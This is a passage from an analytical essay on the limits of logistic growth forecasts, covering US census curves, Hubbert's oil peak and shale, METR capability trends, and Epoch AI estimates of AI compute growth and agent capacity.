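| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17.4% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34.4% |

For 40 years after the last census used in the fit, the forecast was within 4% of every census, even through a world war and the Great Depression. This is a good record for a curve with three constants. But by 2010 the population was 309 million, 57% above the forecast limit. The early accuracy was poor evidence for the limit because a population halfway up the curve takes decades to get near it.

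In 1940 the limit seemed too high rather than too low. The count was about 5 million below the forecast, so Pearl and his colleagues fitted a second curve to all 16 censuses, which gave a lower limit of 184 million. Both curves fitted the past well, and the group declined to say which would better forecast 1950. The population passed both limits in the 1960s, after births rose following the Second World War.

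Pearl and his colleagues always said that a population would stay on its curve only if the conditions for growth did not change seriously. If conditions did change, they would fit a new curve. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any failed forecast can be attributed to a change in conditions. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* notes that Pearl and Reed also allowed for a series of limits, with the population moving on to the next limit well before it reached the current one. It attributes the later excess to the openness of the United States to immigration.

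Even the widest of Modis's margins would have been too narrow. The population was at 47% of its supposed limit in 1910. A 30% margin would have raised the limit to 256 million, but the 2000 census counted 281 million.

### Other curves that fit the same data

Many scientists took the close fits as evidence for a law of growth. The mathematician William Feller argued in *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology* (1940) that other S-shaped curves, based on different assumptions, fitted the same data as well as the logistic. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a population obeys the logistic equation. According to Savageau, the cumulative curve of nearly any well-known probability distribution could describe limited growth. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl Verhulst logistic process* states that the logistic often follows real populations closely even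 where its assumptions are false, and that this has wrongly given it the status of a universal law.

The choice of curve can affect the estimated limit more than the data do. Like the logistic, the Gompertz curve is S-shaped and has three constants, but its growth per head falls linearly with the logarithm of the population instead of the population itself. Winsor, in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no particular reason to expect it to fit a wider range of data than the logistic. A Gompertz curve through the stocks of 1, 6 and 24 units has a limit of about 2,750 and gives 70 for the next year, compared with 51 and 44 for the logistic.

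The same happens with the American population. A Gompertz curve through the censuses of 1790, 1850 and 1910 stays within 5% of every count in between, and Pearl and Reed's logistic stays within 3.3%, so both would look convincing on a graph. But the Gompertz curve has a limit of 10.9 billion Americans, 55 times the logistic's limit. For 1970, the Gompertz curve forecasts 268 million, which is 32% too high, while the logistic forecast is 17% too low.

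Forecasts of AI ability have the same problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR's original study found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the data and placed its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. The S-curve's squared error was less than a tenth of the exponential's. But the comparison gives the S-curve an advantage, because it was fitted to minimise that error, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

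The forecast that AI time horizons would follow an S-curve with an inflection point in mid-2025 also seems to have set its limit too low. An S-curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of a few hours at most, so the limit was well under ten hours. The METR series that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, for which METR reported at least 16 hours. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable and has changed its set of tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but new models appear to have passed the limit within months. A more complex model in the same paper, which treats reasoning as a separate technology, put the inflection point for reasoning a year later, in June 2026.

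*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth patterns to METR's data, including one that levels off, and found that they fitted equally well but gave very different forecasts. The expected date for a horizon of 125 years was the middle of 2032 under exponential growth and the end of 2029 under one of the faster patterns. The pattern that levels off almost never reached that horizon.

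### Hubbert's forecast and the rise of shale oil

The geologist M. King Hubbert started from an assumed limit, the total amount of oil that would ever be produced. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) reasoned that annual production must begin at zero, rise, and return to zero when the oil runs out. The area under this curve is the total, so a forecaster who knows the total and the production so far has little freedom in drawing the rest.

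Hubbert estimated total US oil at 150 billion barrels, of which companies had already produced 52.5 billion, and predicted that production would peak in about 1965. In case his estimate was too low, he drew another curve for 200 billion. The extra third delayed the peak only until about 1970, because production was growing so fast that companies would soon use up the additional oil. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* describes the added 50 billion barrels as arbitrary.

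Hubbert drew his curves by hand, but later writers expressed them as logistic growth in cumulative production. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives a growth rate, r, of 6% a year for both curves. Annual production peaks at rK/4, which is 3 billion barrels when the limit, K, is 200 billion. According to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*, this is about the height Hubbert forecast. Production peaked in 1970 at roughly 3.5 billion barrels, then declined for most of the next four decades.

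But production began to rise again after 2008, when companies learned to extract oil from shale by fracking, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid. The logistic version of Hubbert's higher curve gives about 0.4 billion barrels for 2025. The US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts actual production at 13.7 million barrels a day, or 5 billion for the year, which is a record and about 12 times what the curve gives. It forecasts 14.3 million a day in 2027.

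Hubbert's limit moved because it depended on technology. He counted only oil that companies could produce "by methods now in use", which he put at about a third of the oil underground. He expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak but not to postpone the peak itself, and he was right about that for 50 years. Deming, of the University of Oklahoma, argues that shale oil has falsified Hubbert's theory. That is fair for the total and the long decline, but Hubbert's forecast of the date of the 1970 peak remains impressive.

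The logistic fits conventional oil, without shale, most closely. Modis fitted one curve to total American production up to 2008, when the curve was about 80% complete, and shale then lifted output far above it. He fitted another to conventional production alone, with data up to 2018. That curve was 85% complete, and conventional production stayed close to it apart from a temporary rise between 2012 and 2017. A fixed limit is plausible here because companies can extract only a fixed amount of oil from these fields with the old methods. But this is a good fit to past data rather than a successful forecast, and Modis separated the two kinds of oil after fracking had taken off, which someone forecasting total American production in 2000 could not have done.

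Modis then fitted a separate logistic to shale oil, using data up to April 2018. He expected conventional and shale wells together to produce 2.9 billion barrels in 2025, 42% less than they did. If conventional wells kept to his forecast of 0.86 billion, shale wells must have produced about 4.1 billion, twice what he expected. EIA credits the record output to continued gains in drilling productivity, which let companies extract more oil from each well. The forecast failed for the same reason as Hubbert's, and the curve was also only 30% complete when Modis fitted it.

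### Plotting growth per unit against size

A forecaster can look for a moving limit before trusting a fitted one. *Short-term forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak in India* starts from the straight-line fall in growth per head when it applies the logistic model to an epidemic, and the same property provides a test. The forecaster plots growth per unit against size:

- A fixed limit gives a falling straight line, which meets zero at K.
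- Exponential growth gives a flat line.
- Strong feedback gives a rising line, as when the feedback strength c is above 1 in Cohen's model or the scaling exponent φ is above 1.

For yearly data, an exact version uses the share of each year's closing stock that was added that year. When the limit is fixed, this share also falls in a straight line to zero at K. The table applies this version to the invented stocks of compute.

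| Opening stock | Closing stock | Proportion that arrived during the year | Limit from a line through this point and the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 83% | |
| 6 | 24 | 75% | 51 |
| 24 | 60 | 60% | 96 |
| 60 | 105 | 43% | 150 |

Per-capita growth rates fall as the population grows, as they would with a fixed limit, but they follow a curve that flattens, so a line through each successive pair of points gives a higher limit. The usual growth equation produces the same bend when feedback is weak. In the example with K₀ = 100, N₀ = 10 and c = 0.8, a line through the growth rates at populations of 10 and 30 reaches zero at about 123, but the population eventually levels off at 460.

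Feedback does not always bend the line. When c is below 1, Cohen's model is still logistic, so the line is straight and reaches zero at the final limit of 460. A fitted logistic would then forecast correctly even though K is moving, as long as c stays constant.

The American census shows how suddenly the pattern can change. Population growth per decade fell from 35% in the 1790s to 7% in the 1930s, roughly as a logistic requires. It then rose to 14% in the 1940s and 18.5% in the 1950s. Pearl and Reed's curve gave 7% for the 1950s. The test would have detected the change by 1950, but it showed no sign of it before 1940.

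World population departed from its earlier pattern in the opposite direction when its growth slowed after the 1960s. The faster-than-exponential formula in *Footprints to singularity* stays within 10% of the population estimates for 1700 to 1987 but is more than 17% too high for 2010, so a rising trend need not continue.

Measurement errors can also make growth appear to have a limit when it has none. Suppose that a stock doubles every year, from 4 to 8 to 16, but someone measures the middle value as 8.8. Growth then appears to slow from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold, and the three-point formula gives a limit of 31. An overestimate makes the population look larger and its subsequent growth look slower, so even random errors tilt the line downwards on a plot of growth against population.

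Random variation in growth causes similar trouble. The model in *Determinism, Noise, and Spurious Estimations in a Generalised Model of Population Growth* produces curves that look exponential or logistic regardless of how the population would have grown without noise, and statistical fits to these curves are highly significant. A population fluctuating around its limit is no easier to interpret, since the estimated line may be straight or bend either way, as *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (2021) reports.

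A bend can also appear when the limit is fixed. Ecologists often use a version of the logistic in which growth per head is r[1 − (N/K)^θ]. With K fixed and θ below 1, growth per head falls steeply at first and then more slowly, which looks just like the effect of a rising limit.

AI instances raise a further difficulty because their number closely follows the carrying capacity, K. When K grows exponentially, a plot of their per-capita growth rate is flat. A flat line would normally suggest that the population is far below its limit, but here it could be at 99% of it. Forecasters should therefore plot the growth of compute itself to see how K is changing, since instance counts only show how fast operators use the available compute.

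### When the limit moves too much for a logistic forecast

A logistic forecast needs the limit K to stay nearly constant throughout the forecast. If K grows at a rate g, it is larger by a factor of e^(gT) after a time T. The world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which makes g about 1.2 per year, so K rises by 10% in 29 days. A forecast that holds K constant would have it 45% too low after half a year.

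A forecaster can replace a constant K with a schedule of the data centres already under construction. Large sites take a year or more to build, so decisions made today add little capacity within that time. Beyond the build time, K depends on loans, orders and permits that nobody has agreed to yet, and past instance counts contain almost no information about those decisions. Even within the build time, refitted buildings and more efficient models can raise K.

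The population also has to grow much faster than its limit for the S-shape to appear. With a fixed K, a logistic population takes 9.2/r to rise from 1% to 99% of its limit. For K to change by less than 10% in that time, r must be nearly 100 times g. At the current growth rate of compute, the number of instances would have to double about every two days. Operators can add instances that fast on idle chips if enough customers are waiting, so a logistic curve can describe how instances fill a new data centre. It would not work for a population of robots, because factories take months to build them.

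When K grows about as fast as the population can, the forecast fails in a different way. If g is half of r, the population's growth rate falls from nearly r to g, and the population then stays at half of K as both keep growing. A forecaster who fits a logistic to this slowdown will wrongly predict that growth will stop.

The final limit is very sensitive to the feedback strength, c, when c is close to 1. With K₀ = 100 and N₀ = 10, the limit is 610 if c is 0.85 and 1,810 if c is 0.95. Nobody could hope to estimate c for AI compute to within 0.05, and even that margin either side of 0.9 changes the limit about threefold. Once c reaches 1 there is no finite limit, but a fitting program will still return one if growth per head is falling, as it does in the usual equation even when c is above 1.

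Changes in compute per instance can mislead forecasters even if the chip stock is perfectly predictable. Suppose a company runs 9 million instances on chips with room for 10 million, then switches to a model that needs four times as much compute. K falls to 2.5 million, and the number of instances falls with it, even though the company still has all its chips. If compute and compute per instance both tripled every year, the number of instances would stay level and appear to have reached a natural limit, but it would start to grow again as soon as models stopped getting larger. To avoid this mistake, a forecaster can predict compute in H100-equivalents and convert it into instances only at the end, with a separate assumption about how much compute each instance needs.

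Several improvements that each level off can also combine to look like one long exponential. Ge and colleagues prove this for a product of S-curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced in time. K is such a product, since it depends on the number of chips, the efficiency of each chip and the efficiency of the models. Meyer and Ausubel's rising limit has a similar effect when the pulses come close together. This growth stops when the last improvement runs out, which is hard to foresee from a flat line in the growth-rate plot.

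### Where a logistic forecast still works

The logistic is most reliable when something other than the growth itself fixes the limit. A conventional oil field holds a certain amount of oil, and a finished data centre has a certain number of chips. The forecaster can then measure K directly and needs past growth only to estimate r, for which early data are good. If K has to be estimated from the curve, most of the growth should already have happened. Modis's margins suggest that about 70% of the growth is enough for a rough estimate of the limit, if the process is as regular as energy use.

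A product's market share cannot exceed 100%, but a logistic forecast of that share can still fail. Modis found that fracking's share of American oil production followed a logistic curve and passed half at the end of 2015. In the 1970s, the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti had used the same approach for the shares of coal, oil and gas in world energy, and his curves fitted more than a century of data. Coal and gas began to leave those curves in the mid-1960s and never returned. The fixed ceiling did not make his forecast reliable, because his curves also assumed that coal would keep losing share until it disappeared.

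A logistic with the present K can still be used to estimate how many instances could run if companies stopped adding chips tomorrow. That estimate is useful to a government considering a pause or an investor worried about a glut. It is not a forecast of how many instances there will be, because companies have already paid for chips that will arrive next year.

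## What the growth of AI computing power since 2022 shows

The chips that companies have already received set today's carrying capacity, K, and past sales show how fast it has risen. Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, so most public figures are estimates. The most detailed, from Epoch AI, show that compute has grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023 but still more than doubles every year.

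### How Epoch AI turns chip sales into compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* works out how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Chips designed by these five companies make up the large majority of AI compute. Epoch AI converts each type of chip to H100-equivalents by comparing its maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI companies now use widely, with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

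By this measure, buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Most of the underlying estimates have a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. An error that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the growth rate, but some gaps in the data change over time:

- The records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other three designers. The early totals are therefore too low, which makes early growth look too fast.
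- Epoch AI counts chips when customers receive them, which can be months before they run anything. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install its chips in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.
- Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. This matters little while most chips are new.

Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two.

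### Slower growth since 2023

Luke Emberson of Epoch AI fitted a trend to the compute sold in each quarter since 2022 and reported growth of 3.3-fold a year in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* (2026). *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

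These two results are consistent. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, an average of about 3.3-fold a year. Because that average includes the 2023 surge, 2.5 is the better starting point for a forecast. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a forecast that held K constant would be 37% too low after half a year, compared with 45% at the older 3.3-fold rate.

Epoch AI also estimates that total compute tripled in 2025 and that buyers added 2.7 times as much as in 2024. Working backwards from 20 million gives these totals, in millions of H100-equivalents:

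| Year | Total at the start | Total at the end | Share of the closing total added that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 74% |
| 2025 | 6.7 | 20 | 67% |

The share fell as the total grew, which is the pattern expected in the growth-rate test when a limit is fixed. A straight line through the two points reaches zero at about 51 million H100-equivalents.

That limit already looks too low. A logistic curve that ends at 51 million adds the most compute when the total is about 25 million, which buyers probably reached in the first half of 2026. Additions should shrink after that, but at least one large supplier was still speeding up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its compute shipments from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If sales across all suppliers keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the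 total will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026, and the same calculation will then give a limit of 220 million.

Chips missing from the data also lower the estimated limit. If Epoch AI's records left out half a million H100-equivalents of older chips, adding them to every total would raise the estimate from 51 million to 90 million. If the records left out 1.2 million, the corrected totals would fit exponential growth with no limit.

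Much of the fall in the table is an after-effect of the 2023 surge in sales. Sales rose so quickly that year that each later quarter's purchases were large compared with the stock buyers already had. If sales then grow at a steady 2.5-fold a year, the total grows faster than that at first and then slows to the same rate. In this example, it would grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, even with no limit near.

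### Which views the slowdown fits

Sales growth has also slowed, from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, and that needs a separate explanation. The obvious one on the outside-supply view is that chip factories and memory makers can't expand fast enough. The rise in rental prices in early 2026 supports this. Even so, sales are still growing quickly.

The growth in 2023 may instead have been a one-time surge. An industry that starts with few chips can multiply its purchases sixfold in a year, but it can't easily repeat this once the purchases cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If so, sales growth has returned to a rate that could continue for some time, and the fall from sixfold growth is weak evidence of how close a limit is.

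Juniewicz and You's data also contain some evidence that growth has continued to slow since 2024, but this further slowdown isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that it may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation around the end of 2024, and the GB200, one of the main Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.5 H100s. Compute sales therefore jump when a new generation arrives, even if the number of chips hardly changes. Nvidia has started shipping the next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. If the lull explains the slowdown, growth should pick up once Rubin chips appear in the figures.

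The revenue view is compatible with any growth rate, as long as money keeps coming in. The large cloud companies' capital spending has grown about 70% a year, and AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these imply that compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, close to what Juniewicz and You found. Spending can therefore explain most of the growth, but the sales figures don't show whether the money came from customers or investors.

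The data do not suggest that growth is accelerating, as the AI-labour view expects it to do eventually. The totals in the table imply a scaling exponent, φ, of about 0.8, and a value above 1 would mean faster-than-exponential growth. Adding the 1.2 million chips that may be missing from the totals would raise φ to 1. This is weak evidence against the AI-labour view, because AI systems and robots have done little of the building so far.

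The sales figures also don't show the fall that the overbuilding view predicts, although they would be slow to show one because a chip in storage counts as sold. Many buyers had to wait months to use Nvidia's GB200 servers in early 2025 because the racks overheated, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI expects lasting problems of this kind to reduce sales eventually, since customers won't keep buying chips they can't install, but a surplus could build up before then.

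If total computing power follows a logistic curve, it is still less than halfway to its limit as long as quarterly sales keep growing. This also holds for the chips in use, provided owners retire few of them. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the chips sold three years ago amount to about a sixteenth of current sales, and those sold four years ago to about a fortieth. Even if chips lasted only three years, replacing them would take a small part of current sales.

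If sales continued at the usual rate in the first half of 2026, the total reached about 31 million H100-equivalents by midyear. A logistic limit would then have to be above 62 million. A Gompertz limit would have to be above 84 million, because that curve is steepest at 37% of its limit.

### How many agents the chips can run

K can grow faster than the number of H100-equivalents because of how agents use chips. An agent goes back over the history of its task at every step, and the server keeps a processed copy of that history in memory, called a cache, to avoid computing it again. *Heterogeneous Computing*, a paper from January 2026, argues that the usual models of chip performance overlook this, and that a system can run out of memory capacity while much of its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth goes unused. K is the smallest of several limits, and in that case memory capacity sets it.

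Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once during inference, which means running a trained model. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the standard task, in which the model has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and processes about 1,000 new tokens for each request. The score depends on a chip's arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, the connections between chips and how well it handles low-precision numbers.

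Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold. Blackwell-generation chips provided 73% of the capacity to run agents but 50% of the compute. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, can serve eight times as many agent requests as the older H200.

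For agents that all need the same resources, K therefore doubled about every five and a half months, while compute took almost nine. The figure for K is based on the chips' predicted capacity. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 with the model Kimi K3, the chip reached only about half the speed that the index predicted. If older chips fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would be unaffected. But if every Blackwell chip reached half its predicted capacity and all other chips reached theirs in full, the true growth would be between 2.9-fold and 4.6-fold, depending on how many Blackwell chips were in use a year earlier.

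Other benchmarks give very different ratios for the same chips. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and adds more until the system can no longer respond fast enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results on this test as 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41, compared with 8 on Epoch AI's index. The ratio of 41 comes from the company that sells the chips, and any newer chip looks very good next to an H200 that can barely run one agent at the required speed. The H200 figure is still plausible, since the study of agent teams ran 2.5 agents on each H200 with a model of 27 billion parameters.

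Hardware is unlikely to raise K this quickly again soon. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity to run agents as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's first Rubin system to have about 2.2 times the capacity per chip of the GB300, which itself had eight times that of the H200.

### Agents that use more compute

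Li's result also assumes that agents don't change, but they have been taking on longer tasks. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, lists larger models, longer reasoning and tasks of 20 to 100 steps as the factors that raise the cost of running AI. More steps leave a longer history in the cache. If memory is the scarce input, doubling that history cuts K by about half. If each agent's resource needs tripled every year, hardware growth of 4.6-fold would raise K only 1.5-fold.

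Longer tasks also occupy a place for more time. If an agent needs 100 steps instead of 20 and its context stays the same size, K doesn't change, but the same chips complete a fifth as many tasks per day.

Data on use show rapid growth but don't separate the number of agents from the work each one does. OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many AI models, found that agents had used more tokens than people since 6 February 2026. Agents' use then grew 14-fold while people's grew 2.8-fold, according to Inc. Russia's *Новости* (2026). More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from the cache. Cached tokens need little computation but still take up memory, so the 14-fold increase overstates the growth in computing and may be closer to the growth in memory use. The data also cover only one platform.

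According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At that pace, the figure would rise more than 300-fold in a year, so growth has to slow down soon. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens across the whole market appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Sellers can ration this capacity by raising prices, which encourages customers to use smaller models or run shorter tasks.

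K grows fastest for agents whose abilities stay the same. According to the talk at Conffab, the cost of a given level of ability falls 10- to 100-fold within 6 to 18 months. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes cheap models. The same chips would run far fewer copies of the best models, so a forecast of the number of AI agents has to specify how capable they are.

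### How AI companies and other users share compute

A company's computing limit can rise faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading AI developers used for research, training and running models. The five include Google's and Meta's AI laboratories and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Growth |
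|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1-fold |
| All five | 1.5 million | 6.1 million | 4.2-fold |

Total compute only tripled in the same year, so the five developers' share of all chips sold rose from about 22% to 31%. Their shares of working compute were higher, because some of the chips sold were not yet running.

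The estimates for 2024 are uncertain enough to change how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power appears to have grown. Epoch AI derived OpenAI's compute from the power capacity of its data centres. When it used OpenAI's cloud spending instead, it got 506,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 1.64 million for 2025, a 3.2-fold increase that is hardly faster than the world's. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI published them itself. For Anthropic, it had to combine a 2024 estimate based on spending with a 2025 estimate based on power, which came from a memo by OpenAI, a competitor. Anthropic's cloud bill rose only 2.7-fold in 2025, so the estimate that its compute grew 5.7-fold may be too high.

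Spending in 2026 suggests that the leading companies are still gaining share. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than worldwide sales of compute. They can gain share because much of the world's compute serves other purposes. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, which rents out chips and sells access to Google's own models. Meta used perhaps half of its compute in 2025 to recommend posts and advertisements.

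Some of the growth comes from renting chips from other AI developers. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its Colossus sites by mid-2026, and had about 1.1 million left for its own AI work after renting some to Anthropic. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October.

Ownership of the chips is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

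If the five developers' share of the total kept growing 1.4-fold a year, it would reach 100% by the middle of 2029. A logistic curve through their two observed shares gives 41% at the end of 2026 and 63% at the end of 2028. On that curve, if total sales grew 2.5-fold a year throughout, the developers' own growth would fall from 4.2-fold in 2025 to about 3-fold in 2028 and then approach 2.5-fold. Two uncertain observations can't support a precise forecast, but the developers can't outgrow the total indefinitely, because their share can't exceed 100%.

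Data on these companies alone would then show a slowdown unrelated to the world's limit. The slowdown could be avoided only if the whole industry grew as fast as they do. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would require annual spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. It considers such increases, from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

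If buyers instead added 13 million H100-equivalents every year, as they did in 2025, the total would still grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third.
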